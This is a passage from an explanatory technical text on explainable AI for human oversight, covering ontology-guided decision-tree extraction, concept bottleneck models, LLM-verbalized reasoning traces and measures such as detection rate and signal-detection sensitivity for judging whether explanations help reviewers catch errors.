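Information gain measures how much a feature reduces the uncertainty about the output:

> H(S) = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)
> gain(X, S) = H(S) − Σ (|Sⱼ| ÷ |S|) × H(Sⱼ)

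Here p(c) is the share of cases in S with output c, and Sⱼ is the group of cases with the jth value of feature X. If the network approves half of all applications, H is 1. A feature that perfectly separates approvals from refusals then has a gain of 1, and one that leaves every group evenly split between them has a gain of 0.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, changed step 3. They expected people to find general concepts easier to understand than specific ones, so their version favours features that are general according to an ontology. It first calculates each feature's information content (IC), which is low for general concepts:

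> IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts at or below X) ÷ log(number of concepts in the ontology)
> adjusted gain = (1 − IC) × gain

Their example ontology has 13 concepts. The most general, "entity", has 12 at or below it, so its IC is about 0.03. "Loan applicant" has only two, itself and the empty concept that counts as part of everything, so its IC is 0.73. With some invented gains, the adjustment can reverse the order of two features:

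| | Gain | IC | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific feature | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| General feature | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The tree would split on the general feature, even though the specific one reveals more about the network's output.

This measure of generality depends on how finely the ontology's author divided each concept. In the example ontology, "gender" has "male" and "female" below it, which gives it an IC of 0.46. If the author had not listed those two, its IC would be 0.71 and its adjusted gain would be roughly half as large, even though the network and the applicants would be the same.

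### The study with 63 participants

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) tested the method on people in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*. They trained one network on loan applications and another on heart disease, then extracted small, medium and large trees from each, with and without an ontology, making twelve trees. The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. The loan trees were shown to 34 of them and the heart trees to the other 29.

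In four tasks, participants used a tree to classify a case, judged whether a statement about the tree was true, looked for a change that would reverse an unwanted outcome, and rated which of two trees was easier to understand.

| Task | Measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classify a case** | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Time | 43 s | 24 s |
| | Confidence (1–5) | 4.38 | 4.56 |
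| | Rated clarity (1–5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| **Judge a statement** | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Time | 28 s | 21 s |
| | Confidence | 4.10 | 4.36 |
| | Rated clarity | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| **Find a useful change** | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| | Time | 117 s | 58 s |

The ontology improved every measure, and in the first two tasks the improvement remained after the researchers accounted for each tree's complexity. In the third task, the gain in accuracy was clear only for loans. When participants compared trees side by side, they generally preferred the ones built with the ontology, though for large trees the preference was clear only for loans.

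These are large effects for a change to one formula. However, the study used only one tree for each combination of subject, size and method, so some of the difference may come from the particular trees. The participants were also unusually well prepared, as 28 had doctorates and 47 already knew something about decision trees.

The ontology slightly reduced fidelity, the share of cases on which the tree gives the same output as the network. Average fidelity fell from 92.73% to 92.63% for loans and from 89.23% to 88.17% for heart disease.

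### What a missing concept hides

The study measured how well people read the trees, but for oversight, a reviewer needs to find flaws in the network. The method has a serious weakness here because a feature missing from the ontology gets an adjusted gain of zero, so it cannot appear in the tree however much the network relies on it. The loan ontology had no concept for credit history or education, and credit history dropped out of the loan tree.

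Suppose the network refuses everyone whose credit history is blank, including people who have never borrowed. A reviewer might well object to this rule, but the tree can't show it, even if its fidelity is high. If 5 applicants in 100 have a blank history, a tree that would approve all of them and matches the network on everyone else has a fidelity of 95%, better than any average in the study. But it gets the network's decision wrong in the cases the reviewer needs to see.

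Fidelity for loans hardly changed when credit history dropped out of the tree. We cannot tell from the fidelity figures whether the network made little use of credit history or other features in the tree stood in for it. In the second case, a reviewer would blame the wrong feature.

The ontology can also make a feature look more important than it is. In the small loan tree, the algorithm used gender first because the ontology treated it as more general than marital status or self-employment. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that extracted trees could help reveal discrimination, for example by gender. The tree is a good reason to investigate, but gender's position in it partly reflects the ontology. A better test is to change only the applicant's gender and run the network again.

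This also affects how to read the accuracy scores. One type of statement in the study was that an applicant's level of education could affect the decision. For a tree with no branch on education, the correct answer is that it could not, even if the network always uses education. Participants who saw such a tree could therefore give a quick, confident answer that was right about the tree but wrong about the network.

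A developer can fix much of this with little effort. Before extracting a tree, they can list the features that have no concept in the ontology, and either add concepts for them or give them an average IC instead of a gain of zero. The network's auditors should also see a plain Trepan tree and a sample of cases where the tree's prediction differs from the network's.

Another option is to use a tree as the model. Trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data were 80.5% accurate for loans, compared with 86.0% for the network, and 82.0% accurate for heart disease, compared with 94.7%. These trees were also about twice as complex as the extracted ones. The loss of accuracy is probably too great for heart disease, but a bank might accept the smaller loss for loans in return for a readable model.

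### Choosing comparison cases with Doctor XAI

Doctor XAI uses an ontology to choose the cases on which an explanation is based. It explains Doctor AI, a neural network that makes predictions about a patient's next visit from their medical history. As Confalonieri and colleagues describe it, the method has these steps:

1. Find real patients similar to the one in question. Similarity depends on how close their diagnoses are in ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases.
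2. Create artificial patients from them by masking related diagnoses together. If several diagnoses share the same nearest heading in the classification, the program hides all of them at once.
3. Train a small decision tree on the artificial patients and the network's outputs for them.
4. Follow the patient's path through the tree and display it as a rule.

The second step addresses a problem with LIME and SHAP, which often test a model on impossible cases. Suppose a patient's record contains three codes for different complications of diabetes. If a program deletes one at random, the other two still indicate diabetes, so the prediction may hardly change. Hiding all three shows how much the model's prediction depends on diabetes.

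Using the ontology could increase the rules' fidelity. This makes sense because the ontology here affects which cases the method examines and does not exclude any feature from the rules. The developers judged readability by the complexity of the rules and did not test them on people, though a later study showed ontology-based explanations to clinicians.

The classification still affects which flaws developers can find. If the network has learned to react to how one hospital records diagnoses, the codes involved may be spread across many unrelated headings. Masking one heading at a time could then miss the pattern, and a developer who suspects this would have to group the codes by hospital instead.

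### Concepts that a reviewer can correct

A concept bottleneck model has expert concepts built into it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) made the design popular. One part of the model estimates a set of concepts from the input, and another part calculates the output from those concepts alone:

> concepts = g(input)
> output = f(concepts)

Suppose a model reads knee X-rays and recommends a referral if 2 × (bone spurs) + 3 × (narrowed joint) is above 2. It estimates bone spurs at 0.9 and narrowing at 0.2, so the score is 2.4 and it recommends a referral. A radiologist who sees no bone spurs in the image can set that value to 0. The score then drops to 0.6, and the model no longer recommends a referral.

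When someone corrects a concept, the model also produces a new output. This is an advantage for oversight, because someone who rejects an ordinary model's output has to work out the right answer alone. The explanation is also faithful for the second part of the model, which receives only the concepts, but it does not show why the first part detected bone spurs that weren't there.

Corrections do not always work this well, and their effect depends on how the developers trained the model. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two of the training methods. In independent training, the second part learns from the true values of the concepts, so a corrected value resembles its training inputs. In joint training, both parts learn together from a combined measure of their errors. The estimate for "bone spurs" may then also carry other information that helps to predict the output,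 such as the patient's age, and a correction would erase that information. Independent training therefore looks like the safer choice for a system that relies on reviewers' corrections, unless tests on the actual task show otherwise.

Reviewers also have limited time, and a model may have dozens of concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* suggests asking about the concepts whose true values would be most informative in a given case. According to *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the field still lacks a principled approach to making corrections. A reviewer can also make things worse by changing an estimate that was right.

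As with Trepan Reloaded, the list of concepts limits what people can find. If a fracture matters but the list has no concept for it, the radiologist has nothing to correct. Some newer versions get their concepts from a language model, which saves experts a lot of work, but someone still has to check the list for gaps.

### Medical arguments from LIME and counterfactuals

Experts can also influence an explanation at the last stage, when a program turns its findings into sentences. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, syncope (fainting) and a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic seizure but has a psychological cause.

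The program put the output of LIME and a counterfactual method into fixed templates, with two features in each sentence. For a patient with syncope, the arguments were roughly these:

| Type | Argument |
|---|---|
| Attribution | The attacks happen only when the patient is standing or walking, and lying down helps, so this is very likely syncope. |
| Counterfactual | If the attacks had clear triggers and fluctuated a lot, a psychogenic seizure would be most likely. |
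| Exclusion | There are no clear triggers, and the brain recording shows no pattern specific to epilepsy, so epilepsy is unlikely. |

The counterfactual and exclusion arguments also had a second sentence about the remaining diagnosis.

Before the study, medical experts listed the features relevant to each diagnosis. If one of LIME's two most important features was not on the list, the program replaced it with a less important feature that was. The resulting arguments make medical sense, but they can misrepresent the basis for the model's diagnosis. Suppose the model diagnosed epilepsy mainly because of something irrelevant in the patient's history. A doctor who saw this would have good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but the program would show a textbook symptom instead. It would be much better to keep the feature and warn that experts do not consider it relevant.

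Using LIME here is also a little odd, because the model was a Bayesian network with layers for risk factors, diseases and symptoms. The program could have drawn its arguments from the network's own links and probabilities.

Eight physicians read ten real cases, gave their own diagnoses, and then rated all three arguments for each case. They found the attribution arguments the most comprehensible and plausible, but they mostly would not have used any of the three types to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also disliked seeing the same types of argument for every patient, whether the case was simple or difficult.

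When the physicians wrote their own explanations, they most often described the case as typical of the diagnosis. Their second most common approach was to rule out the other diagnoses, although they gave low ratings to the program's attempts to do this. Liedeker and colleagues think that arguments more specific to each case would do better.

The study does not show whether the arguments help doctors catch errors, because it measured the physicians' opinions of the arguments and not whether they accepted or rejected the program's diagnoses. The physicians also had little room to improve, since all eight made the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases without help.

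### Language models that put a trace into words

Language models produce more natural text than templates, so a developer might use a reasoner to draw the conclusions and a language model only to describe them. *Please, Vadalog, tell me why* (2024) does this for questions about who controls a company. The rule engine Vadalog works out the answer and records its inferences, and the language model Llama 2-70B turns the record into an explanation. *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with LLMs and Ontological Reasoning* develops the same idea.

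Suppose company A owns 60% of B and 30% of C, and B owns 25% of C. A controls B, so together they hold 55% of C, and A controls C. A language model might write that A controls C because it owns 30% of C and controls B through a 60% stake. This is true, but it leaves out B's stake in C. If B sold its shares in C last month, a reviewer who knows about the sale can't tell from this explanation that the conclusion depends on those shares.

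Colombo and Ceri (2025), in *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, warn that language models may make critical omissions of this kind. Their program analyses the rules in advance to find the limited number of patterns in which they can combine, then uses these patterns to generate explanations. They report that the text is about as good as a language model's and is guaranteed to be correct and complete. A bank can also produce it without sending confidential data to another company.

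*Moxia* (2026) applies a similar restriction to mathematics. Ordinary code solves the problem and records each step, and the part of the system that writes the explanation receives only this record, so it cannot add a step. In one counting problem, the language model only extracted the numbers 7 and 3 from the question. If it had extracted the wrong numbers, the explanation would have accurately described the solution to a different problem. MYCIN guarded against this kind of error by first stating how it had interpreted the user's query, which is still good practice.

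### How often the wording is true

The closest measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern a harder task, in which the language model does the reasoning as well as the writing. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used a theorem prover to check about 89,000 statements from 1,768 solutions with the right final answer. The model had learned only from rewards for correct final answers, and 94.6% of its statements were true. An average solution had about 50 statements, of which nearly three were false. A model trained on correct proofs reached 98.2%.

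Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, gave language models statements from an ontology and asked them to select the relevant ones and prove a conclusion. The best model overall, OpenAI's o4-mini, did well when there were few irrelevant statements, and much worse when there were many. These are its results on SNOMED CT without examples or rules in the prompt:

| Irrelevant statements per relevant one | Answers in the required format | Of these, fully correct proofs | Fully correct out of all attempts |
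|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 10 | 78% | 64% | 50% |
| 20 | 62% | 56% | 35% |

Current models would almost certainly score higher, since o4-mini is a small model from 2025 and the researchers limited the length of its answers. But the pattern supports having the reasoner select the statements and the language model describe them. A finished trace contains few irrelevant statements, so describing it should be much easier than finding a proof. When Yang and colleagues removed some of the necessary statements, o4-mini was also good at recognizing that the rest were not enough (an F1 score of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect). A developer could therefore use a second model to check an explanation for omissions.

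*Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) found that models often copy intermediate decisions from their reasoning into their explanations. Developers want this copying when the source is a reliable trace, but copying from the model's own reasoning mainly ensures that the answer and the explanation agree, and both may be wrong.

None of these figures gives the error rate for a particular system, so developers should measure their own. Two numbers are enough to start with:

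> completeness = items in the trace that appear in the text ÷ items in the trace
> correctness = statements in the text that the trace supports ÷ statements in the text

In the company example, the text mentions only two of the three shareholdings, so it is 100% correct but 67% complete. A test that looked only for false statements would have missed the omission. Where completeness matters most, the program can print the trace below the text, or insert the key facts from a template and leave only the connecting words to the language model. Checking fluent text is especially important because language models can also write persuasive explanations of wrong answers.

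### Answers that draw on a knowledge graph

A language model can also look facts up in a knowledge graph before it answers. The graph may supply the whole answer or hardly any of it, and the text can read the same either way. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore sorts answers by where they came from. Suppose a doctor asks which of a patient's drugs interacts with a new prescription:

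| Source of the answer | Example | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| The graph alone | A query finds a recorded interaction with one drug | Whether the record is right and up to date |
| The graph and the model | A query finds three candidates, and the model picks one | Why the model picked that one |
| The model alone | The query finds nothing usable, and the model answers from what it learned in training | The whole answer, against another source |

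The paper gives each category a weight and calculates an overall score for how much a system's answers are based on the graph. This score is useful for comparing systems, but a reviewer needs to know the category of the answer they are checking, because that answer may be fabricated even if the system takes 95% of its answers directly from the graph.

*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) recommends recording more detail, including the version of the graph, the links the program followed and the parts of the answer that the graph doesn't support. A record of the unsupported parts is probably the most valuable for oversight, because it shows a busy reviewer which claims most need checking.

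Some developers go further and allow only answers that the graph supports. The same paper points out that this is justified only where the graph is complete enough. If nobody has recorded an interaction between two drugs, a strict program might report that they are safe together. It should report that it found no record, so the doctor knows to look elsewhere.

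## Choosing measures that show whether oversight improved

After choosing what knowledge to show and how to word it, a developer still has to find out whether the explanation helps reviewers catch more of the system's errors. Testing this takes time and suitable participants, so researchers often measure something easier, such as how short an explanation is or how much people like it. These measures are useful, but one explanation can score better on them than another even though reviewers miss more errors when using it.

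### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three levels:

| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | None | None; a formal property stands in for quality | Comparing the sizes of two decision trees |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Predicting a model's output from its explanation |
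| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or a shorter version of it | Doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help |

Only application-grounded evaluation directly tests whether the system serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim think functionally grounded tests are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property they measure matters. They also recommend comparing a program's explanations with ones that people have written. For a digitalis adviser, the human explanation could be a pharmacist's note on the same recommendation. If doctors miss a wrong dose even with the pharmacist's note, a better text generator probably won't help.

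Most papers on explainable AI do not test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 explainable AI papers. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned something like a human evaluation or a user interview, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their explanations with people.

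The true share is probably well above 0.7%, because the search terms did not include the common phrase "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which reported tests with users. That is still a small minority, and some of the tests were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some researchers only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

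### Formal properties

A developer can calculate an explanation's size or fidelity without any participants. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) lists many other such properties. One is stability, which a developer can test by rerunning the explanation method on the same case. A developer can also replace the model's parameters with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot describe what the model learned.

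These checks are cheap and can rule out a bad explanation before anyone spends money on a user study, but they cannot show what a reader will notice. A rule trace would do very well on tests of stability and faithfulness even if half the rules were medically wrong. The proof-format studies give some support for measuring size, since students rated short proofs as easier, but nobody has tested whether short proofs help people find a false premise.

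### Satisfaction and causability questionnaires

The next easiest option is to ask people what they think of the explanation. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2023) provides two similar lists of seven statements. Researchers who did not build the system answer yes or no to the statements on the goodness checklist. Users who have worked with the system rate their agreement with those on the satisfaction scale from 1 to 5. The satisfaction scale covers whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for the user's goals.

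*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) presents the System Causability Scale. "Causability" is the paper's term for how well an explanation gives a user a causal understanding. Users rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5, including that they understood the explanations in the context of their work and that they could change the level of detail. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. As an illustration, one doctor's ratings of a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease added up to 43, for a score of 0.86.

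Scores on this scale are easy to misread. Someone who strongly disagrees with every statement still scores 0.20, and someone who is neutral throughout scores 0.60. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as average. This figure seems to come from the System Usability Scale, which has an average of 68 out of 100 but uses a different scoring formula. On the causability scale, 0.68 means an average rating of 3.4, only slightly better than neutral. Holzinger and colleagues also warn that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may differ in size from the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", which makes averages hard to interpret.

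The larger problem for oversight is that no statement on either scale covers whether the user noticed a wrong output. One statement on the causability scale even raises the system's score when users did not need more references, such as medical guidelines, so a careful reviewer who wanted to check a threshold against the guideline would lower the score. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel satisfied with an explanation even when their understanding is patchy or wrong.

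These questionnaires can still show that an explanation is confusing or lacks detail. In the 2025 study, participants generally felt that they understood the model's outputs, but the researchers saw signs of a possible mismatch between how people and the model made decisions. A questionnaire alone could not have shown whether this mismatch led to missed errors.

### Tests of understanding

A test of understanding has right and wrong answers. Hoffman and colleagues describe about a dozen ways to test understanding, including asking people to draw a diagram of the system, explain it back to the researcher, or sort cards labelled with concepts from the field. They recommend using more than one method, because people who do well on one may do badly on another. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour.

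*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) shows why ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. The researchers analysed the answers of 49 people who read explanations of a patient's risk of heart disease. The local explanations gave only the rule that applied to the patient. The global ones listed every rule in the decision tree that led to a high-risk result, then named the one that applied. Each type had an easy version and a hard version, which used a larger tree.

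After reading each explanation, participants ticked the features they thought affected the model's output. The error score is the share of all features that they wrongly ticked or wrongly left blank.

| | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understandability (0–1) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rated wordiness (0–1) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
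| Error score | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The explanation that participants rated most understandable also had the highest error score. The differences in ratings were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in errors were not. Many participants preferred the longer, global explanations even though they did not fully understand them.

Part of the gap between local and global explanations may come from the scoring. For a global explanation, the right answer was every feature in the tree, so participants who ticked only the features relevant to the patient lost marks. In the somewhat fairer comparison between easy and hard versions, errors also rose without a clear fall in the ratings. The participants were also mostly under 30 and not patients, so they had little reason to study the rules closely.

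The test did reveal faults that a developer could fix. People confused the different cholesterol measurements. In the hard versions, they also had trouble with the phrase "even if", which introduced a feature that seemed to contradict the result, and about half or more left that feature out.

A reviewer could get full marks on this test and still miss a wrong output, because someone can know which features a model uses without knowing whether it used them correctly. The "glitch detector" task, in which people look for mistakes in an explanation, is probably the closest to oversight of the methods that Hoffman and colleagues list. For a knowledge-based system, a researcher could change one rule in a trace and see whether doctors notice the change. But telling people to look for a mistake makes them more alert than they would be at work.

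### Predicting the system's output

In another common test, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the system's output. In a related task, they say what would have to change for the output to be different. Both tasks are easy to score and do not require experts.

However, a person may correctly predict a program's output without knowing that the output is wrong. A doctor may also catch an error by knowing the right diagnosis, without understanding how the program works. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which too much information on the screen kept people from spotting a model's errors even though they could simulate its behaviour.

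Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a prediction task with real decisions. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and the question for each was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI was right about 18 meals and wrong about 6. For half of the meals, its explanation was four photographs of similar meals, and for the other half, a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognized. The researchers treat these lists as rule-based explanations, although the lists contained no explicit rules.

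In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with its explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
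| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Performance on the prediction task did not differ between the two explanations, but people making decisions caught more errors with the similar meals. A developer who relied on the prediction scores would have had no reason to choose one explanation over the other. Preferences reversed between the experiments, and people making decisions preferred the explanation they missed more errors with. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

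They suggest that effort explains the difference. Nobody can predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, but a person making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Talking may have made them think harder. Thinking aloud is therefore a poor way to estimate how often reviewers miss errors, though it is a good way to learn why.

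This was a low-stakes task for paid online participants, and a doctor might read an explanation more carefully. The results therefore show only that prediction tasks can mislead.

### Trust scales

Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale has eight statements, which users again rate from 1 to 5. Two of them are that the user feels safe relying on the tool for right answers and that the user can count on it to be correct all the time. If a system is wrong in a quarter of cases, a well-informed user should disagree with both statements, so a lower score would be a good sign.

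A high trust score is a good result only if the system deserves the trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias. A single score also combines trust in different parts of the system. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people can be right to trust a system for some tasks and distrust it for others. A doctor might rightly trust a program's advice on potassium but doubt its advice on thyroid disease, and the program would get a middling score.

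Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about trust after each case and comparing the answers for correct and wrong outputs. Even then, the answers show how people feel about an output, not whether they would reject it.

### Reliance

Measures of reliance record what people do with the advice. But *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* includes questionnaires among these measures, so it is worth checking how a study defines reliance.

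Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Eight of them recorded how often people agreed with the advice, and eight recorded how often people switched their answer after seeing it. Neither figure depends on whether the advice was right. The same is true of the weight of advice, a common measure for numerical answers:

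> weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first suggests a dose of 100 units, the system recommends 140 and the doctor settles on 130, the weight of advice is 0.75. Moving toward the recommendation would be good if the right dose were 140 and bad if it were 100.

Two newer measures do take correctness into account. Reviewers answer before they see the advice and again afterwards, and researchers calculate:

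> relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
>
> relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

These two measures leave out cases where the reviewer and the system agreed from the start, since that agreement may have nothing to do with reliance. But this also excludes one of the best outcomes for oversight, when an explanation exposes an error that both made. Suppose a doctor and a program settle on the same wrong dose. The doctor then reads the rule trace, sees that the program used last week's potassium level, and realizes that both answers are wrong.

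Making people answer before they see the AI's recommendation can also change how they behave. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people made the best decisions when they had to do this. If reviewers in the hospital will see the recommendation straight away, a study that makes them answer first may overestimate how many errors they catch.

### Detection and false rejection

The most direct measures come from the four review outcomes. Two rates cover over-reliance (accepting a wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting a correct one):

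> detection rate = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs
>
> false rejection rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

The over-reliance rate is 1 minus the detection rate, and the under-reliance rate is the false rejection rate. Neither rate is informative alone, but in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 of the 22 studies measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Reinhard and colleagues reviewed 107 experiments on explanations and found that researchers often overlooked error detection.

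When both rates fall, it can be hard to tell whether reviewers have become worse at recognizing errors or just more willing to accept everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. It assumes that each output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs usually arouse more suspicion than correct ones, but some correct outputs arouse more than some wrong ones.

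> sensitivity: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)
>
> bias: c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 20% becomes −0.84 and 80% becomes 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the reviewer's average suspicion of wrong outputs and of correct ones. It is 0 if the reviewer cannot tell them apart. Bias, c, shows where the reviewer's threshold lies. It is positive if the reviewer leans towards accepting outputs and negative if the reviewer leans towards rejecting them.

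If a reviewer catches every error, z is infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11.

### An example with 40 cases

Suppose reviewers check 40 yes-or-no recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. The reviewers check one such set without explanations and another, equally difficult set with explanations.

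| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (out of 10) | 5 | 3 |
| Correct outputs rejected (out of 30) | 6 | 3 |
| Outputs accepted | 72.5% | 85% |
| Final accuracy | 72.5% | 75% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 30% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Bias, c | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The last two rows come from the formulas:

> Without explanations: d′ = 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 and c = −½ × (0 − 0.84) = 0.42
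>
> With explanations: d′ = −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76 and c = −½ × (−0.52 − 1.28) = 0.90

With explanations, the reviewers caught two fewer errors but also rejected three fewer correct outputs, so accuracy rose by one case to 75%. Accepting every output without review would have given the same accuracy. Reporting only the final accuracy would make the explanations look like a modest success.

Accuracy hides the loss because most of the outputs are correct:

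> accuracy = share of correct outputs × (1 − false rejection rate) + share of wrong outputs × detection rate

With three correct outputs for every wrong one, a change in the false rejection rate affects accuracy three times as much as an equal change in the detection rate. The fall in detection lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points (0.25 × 20), and the fall in false rejections raises it by 7.5 (0.75 × 10). If half of the outputs had been wrong and the reviewers had kept the same rates, accuracy would have fallen from 65% to 60%. The same change in behaviour can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the share of wrong outputs the researchers put in the study.

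Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. In this example, the explanations do more harm than good if a missed error is more than one and a half times as harmful as a false rejection. This is often the case in medicine, for instance when a missed error means a poisonous dose and a false rejection means a few minutes of checking.

Measuring sensitivity alone would also miss most of the loss, since it falls only from 0.84 to 0.76, while bias changes more. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.84 and only the bias had risen to 0.90, the detection rate would still have dropped to about 31%. These explanations mainly made reviewers more willing to accept outputs, so the developer might try telling reviewers how often the system is wrong, or having them give their own answer first. Oversight would have clearly improved if the reviewers had instead rejected 7 wrong outputs and 3 correct ones,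 which would have raised d′ to 1.81 with c at 0.38.

Buçinca and colleagues' decision experiment shows a similar pattern in real data. Overall accuracy, calculated from the table above, was about 74% with the similar meals and 73% with the ingredient lists, which is not a significant difference. Treating the group averages as one reviewer's rates gives a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of 0.22 for the similar meals, and a d′ of about 0.83 and a c of 0.46 for the lists. These figures are rough, because a proper analysis would calculate them for each participant, but people using the lists appear to have been both worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and more inclined to accept them.

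### Which measures to use together

A study of oversight should therefore report the detection and false rejection rates as its main results, with d′ and c to help interpret them. If a task has more than two possible answers, the study should also report how often reviewers replaced a wrong output with the right one. Asking reviewers which fact or rule they objected to also helps, because someone who rejects a wrong dose for an irrelevant reason may not catch the next wrong dose.

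The easier measures then help developers work out why the explanations failed. If reviewers miss errors and do badly on a test of understanding, the developer should probably start with the wording, as with "even if" in the heart disease study. If they do well on the test, they may not be reading the explanations during real work, or they may lack the medical knowledge to see that a rule is wrong. Rewriting the explanations will not do much about either problem.

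## Designing and running the user study

Detection and false rejection rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the study. With the wrong comparison group or the wrong cases, an explanation can look helpful when it isn't. The steps below use the example of a hospital that has a digitalis adviser and wants to know whether explanations would help its pharmacists catch wrong doses. The pharmacists review past or invented cases, so the study puts no patient at risk.

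### Step 1: Choose the comparison arms

An arm is a group of participants who all see the same version of the system. A full study has five:

| Arm | What the pharmacist sees |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The patient's record |
| Advice only | The record and the recommended dose |
| Rule trace | The record, the dose and the rules that the program applied |
| Domain rationale | The record, the dose and the reasons why those rules are right |
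| Post-hoc explanation | The record, the dose and a SHAP chart |

Without an advice-only arm, which is easy to leave out, the study cannot measure the effect of explanations. Suppose pharmacists choose the right dose in 65% of cases on their own, 74% with advice, and 75% with advice and a rule trace. A study with only the unaided and rule trace arms would report a gain of 10 percentage points from "explained advice", although nine of those points came from the advice alone.

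Published results show a similar gap. In the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) found that people given explained advice outperformed unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people given unexplained advice by only 0.09. Haag excluded 82 articles because they had no suitable control group.

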